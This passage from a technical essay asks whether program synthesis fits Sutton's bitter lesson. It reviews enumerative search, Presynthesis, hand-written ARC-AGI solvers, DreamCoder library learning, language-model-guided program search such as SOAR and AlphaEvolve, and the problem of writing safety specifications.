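A neural network with a billion weights also has too many possible settings to list, but gradient descent can search without listing them. In the greenhouse network, a small change to one weight makes a small change to the total. So when the output for an example is wrong, we can use calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. One calculation does this for every weight at once, and each new example provides another set of directions.

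A program's score usually doesn't show which changes would bring it closer to a correct program. In the example from Herb.jl, `(x + x) + 2` is one symbol away from a correct program, but it gets all four examples wrong. The program `1`, which ignores its input, gets one of them right. A search that scored candidates by the number of correct answers would therefore rank `1` above `(x + x) + 2`.

A better score can sometimes fix this. The near miss is always wrong by exactly 1, so a score based on the size of the error would show that it is promising. But this works only when the outputs are numbers and the near miss's are close to the correct ones. A database query with one wrong condition can return a table that has nothing in common with the right one.

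Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016), in *TerpreT*, tried to apply gradient descent to programs anyway. Their system gave every possible operation at each point in the program a probability and calculated the result of the whole mixture. Gradient descent could then adjust the probabilities until one operation stood out. Constraint solvers, which treat the examples as logical conditions and eliminate whatever contradicts them, did far better in their comparison.

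Gaunt and colleagues also found out why gradient descent struggled. They proved that one simple task has exponentially many local optima, points where every small change makes the result worse even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Gradient descent did best when the system had many more adjustable numbers than the program needed, which may be one reason it works so well for large neural networks. These results are ten years old and cover only attempts to replace the search with gradient descent. Learning can still help by guiding the search, as in the work of Fijalkow and colleagues.

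Another advantage of neural networks is that a trained network keeps what it has learned and can use it on the next task. A plain enumerative search may test a billion programs for one task and then have to start over for the next.

### Presynthesis

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Presynthesis*, found a way to do some of the work of classical program search in advance. They were inspired by the scaling laws of neural networks, which describe how performance improves as the model, the data and the computation grow. They suspect that program search also has a scaling law, by which a synthesiser with enough computing resources should find the right program faster the more detail it tracks about what programs do.

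They explain the idea with a language that has only 16 programs. Each program has two steps, and each step doubles the number, quadruples it, adds 1 or adds 2. The synthesiser must find a program that turns 1 into 6 and 2 into 10. If it tracks only whether results are odd or even, it can exclude four programs using the first example, because 6 is even. If it tracks the remainder after division by 4, it can exclude 14. The two programs left are "quadruple, then add 2" and "add 2, then double". The second example rules out the latter, which turns 2 into 8.

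But tracking more detail takes more work, because the synthesiser has to work out the properties of every partial result, including many that lead nowhere. In a realistic language, this can take more time than it saves.

Presynthesis does this work once for each language, before any task arrives. It builds a large map of how each operation changes the tracked properties, for all inputs up to a certain size, and records which inputs can lead to each point on the map. When a task arrives, the synthesiser works backwards from the desired output, ignoring every point that the given input can't reach. It then runs an ordinary search on the small part of the map that remains.

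The main test used 3,817 tasks, each with 17 examples, in SQL, the standard language for database queries. The system solved 2,604 of the tasks within ten minutes each, with a median time of a hundredth of a second. It solved 15% more than the best earlier system, Cubes, which was designed for SQL and also received hints about which functions to use.

To test their scaling hypothesis, Dong and colleagues added the tracked properties one at a time. They started with the number of rows in a table, then added the number of columns, whether a column's contents came from an input table, and whether a column held numbers or text. With presynthesis, the solving time kept falling and ended at 16% of the time needed without tracking. Without presynthesis, the solving time fell at first but then rose because the tracking itself took too long.

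The hypothesis held over the range tested, but preparation took much longer as properties were added. It took about a second with one property, a minute and a half with three, and just over 12 hours with all four, which produced 68 gigabytes of stored files. Preparation time therefore grew more than 30,000-fold between one property and four, for a speed-up of at most 6.3 times. This may still be worthwhile for a service with many users, since the preparation is done only once. In a second test, on text editing, the gains were already shrinking. The most detailed version took 55 times as long to prepare as the one before it, but cut the average solving time by 12% and solved no additional tasks.

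The extra speed also brought few new solutions in SQL. Without presynthesis, the same system solved 2,587 tasks, only 17 fewer than with it. Presynthesis made the system hundreds of times faster on the tasks that both versions solved, but largely by removing a start-up delay, typically nine seconds, that hardly matters when the time limit is ten minutes.

Of the 1,213 tasks the system didn't solve, 653 needed features that its version of SQL lacked, so no amount of searching would have helped. Another 543 mostly involved complicated queries and ran out of time. The next improvement on the curve also depends on people thinking of a fifth property to track. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that working out precise rules of this kind is very hard.

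### The letter and the spirit of the lesson

A method can use unlimited computation without improving in proportion. Sutton writes that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily", and program search literally does, since it can keep any number of processors busy and Levin's version will eventually solve any problem that has a checkable solution. But Sutton's argument from the falling price of computation has force only if cheaper computation brings substantial improvements within a few years or decades. Whether program search scales in the sense he intended therefore depends on how much it improves as computation increases.

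Search can succeed even when the space grows exponentially, as it does for both programs and chess. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and chess is Sutton's first example of search winning. But a chess program that looks one move less far ahead still finds a move, often a good one, while a synthesiser that stops one step short of the solution usually produces nothing useful. Sutton considers it essential that general methods can find good approximations, and plain program search is weakest at this.

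Program search and neural networks both have diminishing returns. Hanley, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!*, quote Chollet's remark that brute-force program search improves logarithmically with computation, which means that each equal gain takes several times as much computation as the last. They point out that steady gains in neural networks' performance have likewise required exponential increases in size, data or training time. Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 experiment with programs sampled from a language model also showed a logarithmic curve. The critic therefore can't dismiss program search just because its returns diminish. But a single training run improves a network on a vast range of tasks, while enumerative search has to repeat its exponential computation for each task.

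Achille and Soatto argue that a system with unlimited time could solve every checkable task by brute force without learning anything, and they compare such systems to savants. Scores that ignore time can't distinguish these systems from ones that have learned something useful, so Achille and Soatto propose measuring success per unit of time or computation. Plain enumeration does badly by that measure on anything but short programs.

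How much more computation helps depends mainly on how many plausible choices there are at each step and how many steps the solution needs. Better guidance reduces the number of choices. A language with more powerful primitives reduces the number of steps, and Chollet thinks that brute-force search in the right language could solve ARC-AGI puzzles at a human level. If people have to supply the guidance and the language, program synthesis improves only as fast as people can improve them, as the critic says. The classification premise is false of program synthesis only if more computation can also improve the guidance and the language.

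## The parts of program synthesis that people still choose

In most program synthesis systems, people supply the language and much of the guidance, as researchers in the field openly acknowledge. Chaudhuri describes the aim of neurosymbolic learning, which combines code with neural networks, as injecting people's symbolic knowledge into deep learning. Users can build their insights about the likely solution into the language, which the survey describes as an advantage. A critic could cite this as a clear case of built-in human knowledge.

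But, as Brooks argued, people also make many choices when they build a neural network. The classification premise depends on those choices differing in some way that matters from the ones people make in program synthesis.

### Two lists of choices

People choose four main parts of a synthesis system: the language, its primitives, the search heuristics and the specification. The language determines which kinds of value exist, such as numbers or grids, and how operations can combine. The search heuristics determine which programs the system tries first, which it skips and how it scores partly correct ones.

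A designer can build a lot of knowledge into a language before any search starts. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021) presents a solver that describes each ARC-AGI grid as a stack of objects on a coloured background. An object is either a single point or a shape that fits in a rectangle. The shape can fill the rectangle, trace its border, form one of two checkerboards or one of two crosses, or follow a custom pattern. Ferré put these shapes in the language because they seemed likely to come up. With 30 seconds per puzzle, the solver got 29 of the 400 training puzzles right, but only 6 of the 400 evaluation puzzles, which developers are not supposed to look at. The evaluation puzzles may be harder, but we would also expect this gap if the language suited the puzzles its designer had seen.

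Heuristics need similar care, and someone has to think of a better one when the first choice fails. *ConceptSearch* (2024) warns that counting the wrong cells, an obvious way to score a near miss on a grid puzzle, can mislead the search because very different programs can produce almost identical grids.

The table compares these choices with the ones people make in building a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

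| What the choice settles | Program synthesis | Specific to one domain? | Transformer | Specific to one domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system can express | Language | Usually, unless it is a general-purpose language | Architecture: the layers and how they connect | Hardly, since similar designs handle text, images and sound |
| The basic units | Primitives | Usually | Tokenizer, which cuts text into fragments from a fixed list | Slightly, since the list suits some languages better than others |
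| Where to look first | Search heuristics | Often, though "shortest first" is general | Gradient descent and its settings | No |
| What counts as success | Specification | Yes, and each task needs its own | Training objective, such as predicting the next fragment | No for prediction, yes for rewards on particular tasks |
| Where knowledge of the subject comes from | Primitives, and example problems for a learned guide | Yes | Choice of data | Yes |

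Most of the transformer's hand-chosen parts carry over from one domain to another, but the data doesn't. Rogers, in the post for ICLR Blogposts, describes how developers now select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. Rogers compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. So people put domain knowledge into both kinds of system, and the critic can't object to program synthesis merely for that reason.

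Adding a domain takes more human work with program synthesis than with a neural network. A network's developers can often use existing material, even if it is untidy. Diehl writes in *Program Synthesis* that statistical models can learn something useful from huge public collections of inconsistent and undocumented code, while a synthesiser needs formal specifications or a carefully chosen set of problems for every domain. Writing a good DSL also requires someone who understands the domain well enough to choose its basic operations.

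A synthesiser could avoid this by using a general-purpose language such as Python. The first two rows of the table would then be much the same for both systems. But "find the shapes" might take twenty lines of ordinary code, and each extra line multiplies the number of programs to search. A domain-specific primitive lets people replace a great deal of computation with a little knowledge, which is what Sutton warns against.

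### Hand-written solvers on ARC-AGI

Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* recounts that entrants in the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, tried decision trees, genetic algorithms and several kinds of neural network, but none worked without hand-coded knowledge about the puzzles. Many entrants wrote their own domain-specific languages, all specific to ARC, with operations for finding, rotating and resizing objects.

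Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as Icecuber, won with about 20%. According to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), Wind wrote 142 functions that each turn one grid, or a piece of one, into another. The solver applied them to the input, then to the results, and so on until it produced grids that matched the required outputs. Ferré quotes Wind as saying, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI."

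People often cite a much higher figure, close to 50%, for this style of solver. Knoop attributed it to an ensemble of several solvers, but no team submitted one in 2020. *ARC-AGI-2* explains that a later analysis pooled all the entries and found that 49% of the hidden puzzles had been solved by at least one team. Most of the successful entries used brute-force search. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) concludes that brute force could technically have scored 49% in 2020. This is a little generous, because the rules allowed only three answers per puzzle, and a real ensemble would have needed a way to choose among its solvers' answers.

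The gap between 20% and 49% suggests that different teams had thought of different primitives. If every language had contained the same ones, the entries would have solved mostly the same puzzles. The gap also suggests that such solvers could be improved simply by adding more primitives. But the best score by any method had risen to only 33% when the 2024 competition began.

People still choose the primitives partly because search can't make up for a missing concept. Suppose a puzzle asks for the most symmetrical shape, and the domain-specific language (DSL) has no operation for symmetry. It may be possible to build one from simpler operations, but the resulting program will probably be too long for the search to find. *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* (2024) sets this problem aside by assuming that the DSL already contains every primitive the puzzles require,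 so the test puzzles need only new combinations of them. That is a reasonable way to study search, but people still have to anticipate every concept.

The other reason is depth, the number of steps in a solution. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found that unguided search rarely exceeded 30% on version 1, while the best guided systems reached 72–80%. It put the average solution at 1.3 steps in version 1 and 2.7 in version 2. With Wind's 142 functions, 1.4 extra steps would mean about a thousand times as many chains. The designers of version 2 also aimed to make brute force less useful.

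Hand-written solvers therefore fit the classification premise well. More computation improved them a little, but their progress depended mostly on people thinking of better operations.

### AlexNot

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a purely symbolic solver with no neural network, named AlexNot as a play on AlexNet. It makes some headway on Version 2, which was supposed to be out of reach for this kind of program.

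AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. A 30×30 checkerboard, for instance, has 900 cells, but a short rule can reproduce all of them. A program scores well if it is short and gets little wrong. The search can use this score to compare imperfect programs, which a pass-or-fail test wouldn't allow. The search is evolutionary, like genetic programming, and hand-written pattern-matchers guide it with concepts that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting, and whether two things are the same. AlexNot ends with a range of plausible programs instead of a single answer, and people can read all of its reasoning.

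AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set for version 2, or 16 of the 120 puzzles. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035, or less than half a cent for the whole set. Case and Danger describe the score as on par with the top three in the 2025 competition. It is close to the third-place score of 12.64% but well below the 24.03% of the winner, a neural system called NVARC. Those teams also faced hidden puzzles, whereas AlexNot's developers could see the public ones. Among systems that could be compared on both, Vahdati and colleagues found that scores were typically 10 to 20 percentage points higher on public puzzles. Many of those systems had much higher scores than AlexNot, so the same gap shouldn't be subtracted from its score, but the comparison with the 2025 winners still favors AlexNot.

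The result of combining AlexNot with NVARC is more convincing because it comes from hidden puzzles. Together they scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, 7.5 points more than NVARC alone. The two scores may not come from exactly the same puzzles, so the difference is only a rough measure of what AlexNot added. Still, it suggests that a symbolic solver that needs little compute can find answers that a neural network misses. The approach did not stay competitive for long, as Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

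Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept. They argue for making AI more symbolic, partly so that people can check it and partly so that it can run on cheap hardware, but they explicitly do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They evidently had Sutton in mind when they titled their conclusion "The Sweet Lesson of Actually Understanding Stuff". They also stress that AlexNot can easily spread its work over many processors.

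The bitter lesson concerns how much a method improves as its budget grows, so neither a low price nor parallel processing answers it. NVARC cost about $0.20 per puzzle, roughly 5,700 times as much as AlexNot. In the earlier example with 20 choices per step, multiplying the budget by 5,700 would take an exhaustive search only about 2.9 steps further. Those extra steps could help a lot on puzzles that need 2.7 steps on average, but only if the language already had the right operations. An evolutionary search with good pattern-matchers might do better, which could be tested by measuring its score at many different budgets.

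AlexNot's knowledge also came from its developers. The 2025 winners instead needed hundreds of thousands of artificial training examples, which also took human work to produce. But a team with more computing power can generate more examples, while new pattern-matchers take more thought. A variant called AlexNot-ODE rediscovered known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements, which is good evidence that the general method carries over to other domains. The operations presumably don't, since "find the shapes" doesn't help with finding equations.

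### Systems that extend their own language

Case and Danger also sketch a way to combine language models with AlexNot and DreamCoder. DreamCoder, which built its own library of physics procedures, is the best-known example of library learning, in which a system finds useful fragments in its earlier solutions and adds them to its language as new primitives. If this worked well enough, people would no longer have to write the language, and the critic would lose the main reason for calling program synthesis hand-built.

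Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented DreamCoder in 2020. The system alternates between "wake" and "sleep" phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of problems. In the sleep phase, it rewrites its solutions to expose the parts they share, and adds the best of those parts to its library. It also trains a neural network to predict which parts of the library a new problem will need, using both its own solutions and "dreams", which are problems it makes up by running random programs from the library. It then tries the original problems again with the improved library and network.

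Chaudhuri's physics example shows how the layers build up. One of DreamCoder's starting primitives, `fold`, works through a list and combines its items. The system used `fold` and addition to make a procedure that adds up the components of a vector. It then combined that procedure with `zip`, which pairs up two lists, to make the dot product, which multiplies matching components and adds the results. Later programs could use the dot product in a single step. Chaudhuri also credits DreamCoder with solving list-processing problems and designing complex scenes, some of which were beyond the purely neural methods of the time.

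A library can greatly reduce search. If a language offers 20 choices at each step and a solution takes eight steps, there are about 26 billion possible programs. If the system learns ten new primitives, there are 30 choices at each step, but the solution might now take only four steps. That leaves 810,000 possible programs, about 32,000 times fewer. But the new primitives enlarge the search when they don't shorten the solution. A problem that still takes eight steps now has about 656 billion possible programs, roughly 26 times as many as before. A good guide can limit this increase by ignoring the irrelevant primitives.

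The system therefore has to choose what to keep. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) give the usual measure, which multiplies the size of a fragment by the number of solutions that contain it. A fragment with six operations that appears in three solutions scores 18, and one with two operations that appears in eight solutions scores 16, so the first ranks higher. They prove that finding even the single best fragment is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, so practical systems have to take shortcuts. Stitch, a 2023 successor to DreamCoder, made this compression step at least a thousand times faster.

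Speed doesn't help if the system compresses the wrong problems. The usual measure is based only on past solutions, so it works best when future problems resemble them. Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested whether people also rely only on past solutions. They asked 60 people to build patterns on a 10×10 grid from a few basic patterns and operations. Participants could save any pattern they made as a "helper" for later. Half got a sequence in which each pattern extended an earlier one. The other half got groups of four patterns that shared a hidden piece, with no quick way to turn one pattern into another.

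People seemed to choose helpers by anticipating the puzzles to come. Neither DreamCoder-style compression nor a language model, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting, did this. The experiment used small puzzles in a sequence designed to disadvantage backward-looking methods, so it doesn't show that machines can't learn to anticipate. But an advanced AI would face changing problems all the time, and a library that fits past problems could make new ones harder to solve.

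According to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, an early attempt to use DreamCoder on ARC-AGI solved some puzzles and created new primitives, but it covered only a small subset of the easier puzzles. The attempt also left out DreamCoder's neural guide, so it did not test the full method.

A more basic limitation is that DreamCoder can learn only from problems it solves. If every problem is too hard for the first search, DreamCoder has no solutions to compress. People therefore have to provide some problems that are easy enough to solve with the starting language, and others that become solvable as the library grows.

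Some later systems use neural networks here. In LaSR, which Chaudhuri's survey also covers, a language model suggests general concepts that guide the search for equations, and the system has found a new scaling law for language models. Vahdati and colleagues list a system by Eric Pang that builds up a library across ARC puzzles, with a language model writing the programs. It scored 77.1% on the public evaluation set for version 1, at $3.97 per puzzle. HOUDINI's library stores small neural networks instead of code. People can see from its programs how the networks fit together, but not what happens inside each one.

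Of these methods, library learning offers the best reply to the classification premise. DreamCoder's starting primitives for physics were hardly more specialised than those of an ordinary programming language, and it learned about vectors from the problems, much as a transformer learns from data. This suggests that a synthesis system doesn't have to depend on a hand-written DSL. It still needs a supply of suitable problems, each with a specification. Training a language model is easier in this respect, because the model predicts the next fragment of a text and any text already contains the right answer.

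### Who writes the specification

The designer of an ARC puzzle has already written its specification. A specification is much harder to get right for a program with important effects in the real world. The greenhouse program provably never opens the window in the rain. But on a hot, rainy day the closed window might kill the plants. The program would still meet its specification, which left out something the gardener cared about.

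The gardener could instead require that the greenhouse never gets hotter than 35°C. This is closer to the real goal, but proving it takes both the program and a model of how sunlight, wind and the window affect the temperature. If the model leaves out the heater, the plants may die even if the proof has no errors.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple published in 2024 with Tegmark, Omohundro and others, applies this approach to advanced AI. In the proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model. The AI itself can be a neural network that people can't interpret. But somebody has to produce the world model and the specification, and people need to understand both to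 trust the result.

One objection is that this repeats Cyc, for which 2,000 person-years of work weren't enough. A safety specification might be even harder to write, since people disagree about what counts as harm and often recognise it only when they see it.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that AI systems can help draft the models and specifications. This would reduce the work of writing, which was a large part of Cyc's problem, but the results would still need checking. Cyc's staff added about 15,000 assertions per person-year. If people could check a machine's entries ten times as fast, a world model of Cyc's size would still take 200 person-years to check. AI could help with the checking too, but then people would have to trust that AI.

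A better answer to the objection may be to narrow the goal. Cyc was meant to cover all of common sense, whereas a safety proof for a power grid needs a model of only the grid. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme in 2024, directed by Dalrymple, to develop tools for this kind of work in areas such as energy and telecommunications. Engineers in these fields already have good mathematical models and can say fairly precisely what must not happen.

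The results in Chaudhuri are narrower still. Researchers have mostly proved that learned control programs behave smoothly or remain stable, and in a few cases that they do everything their specification requires. These guarantees are useful for a robot arm, but they are far from a proof that a general-purpose AI will do no serious harm, and more computing power would solve only part of the problem. Engineers can define stability in an equation, but "serious harm" is more like the cat in the photograph, which people can recognise without being able to define it. Designers could train a neural network to recognise harm and let the specification refer to its output. The proof would then be only as trustworthy as that network, which people can't read.

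## Program search guided by language models

Older synthesis systems depended on people to design the programming language and to provide much of the guidance for the search. A language model can guide the search itself, and because it has learned from an enormous amount of code, it can write whole programs in an ordinary language such as Python instead of combining primitives from a short list.

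Take the puzzle in which each output shows the largest grey shape in red. A typical system works in a loop:

1. The model receives the example grids as text and writes a Python function that should turn each input into its output. The system asks for many such functions, sometimes thousands.
2. An ordinary Python interpreter runs each function on the example inputs and compares the results with the right outputs.
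3. When a function fails, the model receives the function, the grid it produced and the grid it should have produced, and writes a revised version.
4. Functions that get every example right run on the new input. They may disagree, so the system usually submits the most common results.
5. In some systems the functions also become training data, and the loop starts again with an improved model.

Feeding failures back to the language model makes near misses useful. A plain search can't identify which change would fix a program that is almost right. But if the program colors the smallest shape red instead of the largest, a language model given that output has a good chance of guessing that `min` should be `max`.

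### Which choices the model takes over

People no longer have to write the DSL. A language model has learned from many functions that do something like "find the shapes", so it can write all twenty lines of ordinary code in one go. It can also write a helper function for any concept it needs, such as symmetry, so nobody has to anticipate every concept a puzzle might use. Most of the hand-written search heuristics also become unnecessary, because the model tends to write plausible programs first.

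People still provide the specification and decide how to present a puzzle to the model and how to rank programs that fail. The model also learned from text that people wrote, as Rogers would object. But one trained model can write code for many domains, so a new domain no longer needs its own language.

The tradeoff is that a neural network now guides the search. People can read the finished program, but the knowledge that led the model to propose it is in the weights.

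### More programs per puzzle

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt described an early system of this kind, which took about six days to build. For each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs and then about 3,000 revisions of the 12 most promising ones. The system solved half of a sample of 100 public puzzles when allowed three answers per puzzle. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-4o solved only 9% of the public puzzles when it answered directly.

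Before revisions, accuracy rose by about three percentage points each time the number of programs doubled. A smaller run with 2,048 programs per puzzle scored 43%, and ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million per puzzle. This is consistent with Greenblatt's curve, since the 15 to 16 doublings between 2,048 and 100 million would raise the score to about 90%. If computation gets a hundred times cheaper every decade, as Knoop estimates, the budget for 2,048 programs would cover 100 million after about 23 years.

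Greenblatt's prompts contained worked examples of careful reasoning, and later versions also listed where each colour and shape was, because GPT-4o was very bad at reading grids from images. Reaching 37% would have taken around 43,000 programs per puzzle with the first version of the prompt, but took about 4,000 with the best version. A few days of human effort therefore replaced a roughly tenfold increase in computing power. Sutton expects gains of this kind to look good for a few years and then stop mattering.

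In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length in words before answering, scored 87.5% on version 1. Models also became far better at writing the programs. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash write at most 16 programs per puzzle and scored 55% on the public puzzles of version 2, which are much harder. GPT-4o had needed 500 times as many programs to reach 50% on the easier version. The reduction in computation is less than 500-fold, because Gemini 3.5 Flash also reasons before it writes each program. Still, most of the progress since 2024 has come from better models, and very little from drawing more samples.

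### The same network with and without programs

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, tested whether writing a program helps at all. They trained two copies of the same network, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, on the same puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program from the examples, while the other learned to predict the output grid directly. To create the puzzles, people first wrote 100 programs by hand, each with an English description and a routine for making new inputs. Language models then recombined these into 100,000 new puzzles with solutions.

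On the 400 public evaluation puzzles of version 1, the copy that wrote programs solved 18.8% with 2,048 attempts per puzzle, and the copy that predicted grids solved 15.3%. They mostly solved different puzzles, so a system that used a predicted grid only when no program fitted the examples reached 26.5%. Networks of the same kind solved much the same puzzles when Li and colleagues retrained them from other random starting points, so luck in training doesn't explain the difference. Programs did better at counting and at rules that combine several ideas, while direct prediction did better at judgements of appearance, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical.

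This is good evidence that a program can do more than restate an answer the network could already produce. If the programs had only restated such answers, both copies should have solved nearly the same puzzles.

Li and colleagues found that accuracy hardly improved when they increased the number of seeds from 25 to 100 but kept the number of generated puzzles at 40,000. It did improve when they generated more puzzles from the same 100 seeds, and more attempts per puzzle also helped. They conjecture that each seed introduces a few core concepts, so that after enough seeds the model has encountered all the important ones and the method can then improve with computation alone.

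A defender of program synthesis needs something like this to be true, because then the amount of human work can stay fixed as the system grows. But the evidence covers a narrow range, and accuracy in those experiments stayed at around 15% or below. The seeds also came with a hand-written library of routines for finding shapes and symmetries. Li and colleagues concede that their system starts from knowledge that people encoded, and would prefer one that discovered that knowledge itself.

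A larger version used 400,000 training puzzles and up to 20,000 programs per test puzzle. The copy that wrote programs solved 38.0% of the test puzzles. The copy that predicted grids solved 29.1%, or 39.3% if it first trained briefly on each test puzzle's examples. Together they solved 54.4%, not far below the 60.2% that an average person solves.

### Training on its own attempts

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) presents SOAR, a system that uses no hand-written programs. For each puzzle, a language model writes 3,000 Python programs and then makes 3,000 revisions, mostly of the more promising ones. The system trains the model on a selection of these attempts and repeats the process.

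DreamCoder could learn from real puzzles only by solving them, and a weak model solves few. SOAR also learns from failed attempts. Suppose the model should have turned the largest shape red, but its program turns the smallest one red. That program is correct for a different puzzle, whose outputs are whatever the program produced, so SOAR pairs the program with those outputs and trains the model on the result. In a test on the training puzzles, the best mixture of relabelled attempts raised accuracy from 29.3% to 36.5%. Training on correct programs alone achieved most of that gain, raising accuracy to 34.7%.

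The table gives the share of the 400 public evaluation puzzles from version 1 that three of the models solved.

| Model | One program | 6,000 programs | 3,000 programs and 3,000 revisions | The same search after training with SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | 1.5% | 12.9% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Mistral, 123 billion weights | 2.5% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

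Without training, search with the smallest model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle, and models with more than 32 billion weights did hardly better than the one with 32 billion. Training raised the whole performance curve, though each new curve also flattened. Pourcel and colleagues reached a score of 52% by pooling the programs of five models.

The term "self-improving" needs some qualification, because much of the smallest model's gain probably came from larger models. The smallest model reached 19.9% when trained only on attempts by models of its own size, and 33.0% when trained on attempts by all five models, though these also came from more rounds. Two further rounds on the test puzzles, without their answers, brought it to 36.3%. Gains also shrank from round to round, and the programs for puzzles that SOAR had already solved became more alike.

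Even so, SOAR addresses the point on which the classification premise depends, because more computation improved the guidance and nobody had to write a DSL or a set of model solutions. People still supplied the prompts, 400 training puzzles with their answers, and the rules for choosing which attempts to learn from.

### New algorithms

In all of these experiments, someone already knew the right answer, but FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, used a similar loop on open problems in mathematics. One is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions the record was 496 points, and FunSearch found a set of 512. People wrote most of the program. The language model wrote and rewrote one function, which selected the next point to add, and a checker counted the points.

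AlphaEvolve, its successor, can rewrite whole programs. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues used it to write decoders for quantum computers, which make frequent errors. A decoder is a program that infers from measurements which errors have occurred. When AlphaEvolve had to use a special language of 38 operations, the best of its 5,144 programs failed on 4.26% of the test cases. In unrestricted Python, it found a decoder that failed on 1.95%, while the most accurate published decoder in the comparison failed on 2.80%. AlphaEvolve's decoder took 168 milliseconds per case, which is faster than the published one but too slow to correct errors as they happen. This is one test on one error-correcting code, but the special language did limit what the search could find.

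The same work shows that search can manage without a language model on some problems but not others. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues ran an evolutionary search that started from random programs in the special language and found decoders that failed on about 4.1% of cases, compared with 5.45% for their improved version of a standard published decoder. In three separate runs on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, an evolutionary search with no language model found no program that fitted all the examples of any puzzle.

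Much of this difference probably comes from how the programs were scored. A small improvement to a decoder lowers its error rate slightly, which steers the search in the right direction. The puzzle search scored each program by the share of example grids it got completely right, and almost every random program gets none right. The language model is therefore most valuable where partial progress is hard to measure.

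### Formal proofs and ordinary language

The International Mathematical Olympiad has become a test of whether formal search has an advantage over reasoning in ordinary language. A proof in a formal language such as Lean is a kind of program, and a computer can check every step. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for Lean proofs, and its partner system for geometry together solved four of the six problems and scored one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

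A year later, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary language. A system from the company Harmonic also solved five, with proofs in Lean, so formal search was still improving but was no longer ahead.

Formal proofs can still be checked more reliably than proofs in ordinary language, which experts have to read and in which they can miss mistakes. In 2026 language models also write machine-checked proofs about software in use, though Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that this can take hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of text they process. People can use ordinary language to find a proof and a formal language to verify it, so explicit programs still have an important, though smaller, role.

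Work on ARC also moved from programs towards natural language. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, ARC Prize described it as a working example of search over reasoning in ordinary language, and observed that its accuracy on a mathematics test rose with the logarithm of computation, as Greenblatt's had on the puzzles. Jeremy Berman, an independent researcher, first used a language model to evolve Python programs, and later used one to evolve instructions in plain English. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives his scores on version 1 of ARC as 53.6% with Python and 79.6% with English. He had also switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the much stronger Grok-4, so we can't tell from these scores which change helped more.

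### The puzzle results of 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation released the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles of version 2, where the previous year's winner had scored 24.03%. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Their systems had to run without internet access, so they could not use the largest commercial models.

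NVARC, the 2025 winner, tackled puzzles by searching for output grids rather than programs. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), the system starts with a network of about 4 billion weights. For each puzzle, it makes 128 altered copies of the examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring them, and trains the network on these copies. It then presents the new input to the network in 16 versions and searches for output grids that the network rates as highly probable. It usually chooses the grid that comes up most often. Each puzzle takes about 9 to 23 minutes.

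*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) would count this as a refinement loop, its term for repeatedly using feedback to improve a candidate solution, which can be either a program or the weights of a network. NVARC refines weights, but it used programs to make training data before the competition. About 90% of its training puzzles were artificial, produced by code that a language model had written.

Nguyen and Trinh tried to improve NVARC with a hand-designed language for puzzle rules. They generated 12,000 rules that all behaved differently and used them to make almost 96,000 puzzles, checking carefully that each puzzle's examples ruled out similar rules. None of this helped, but further training on 1,920 records of real puzzles raised the average score on hidden puzzles from 28.96% to 31.72%. Li and colleagues had found that artificial puzzles helped, but a language model had made theirs by varying real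 puzzles. The hand-designed rules differed from real ones in many ways. For example, they never produced an output larger than its input.

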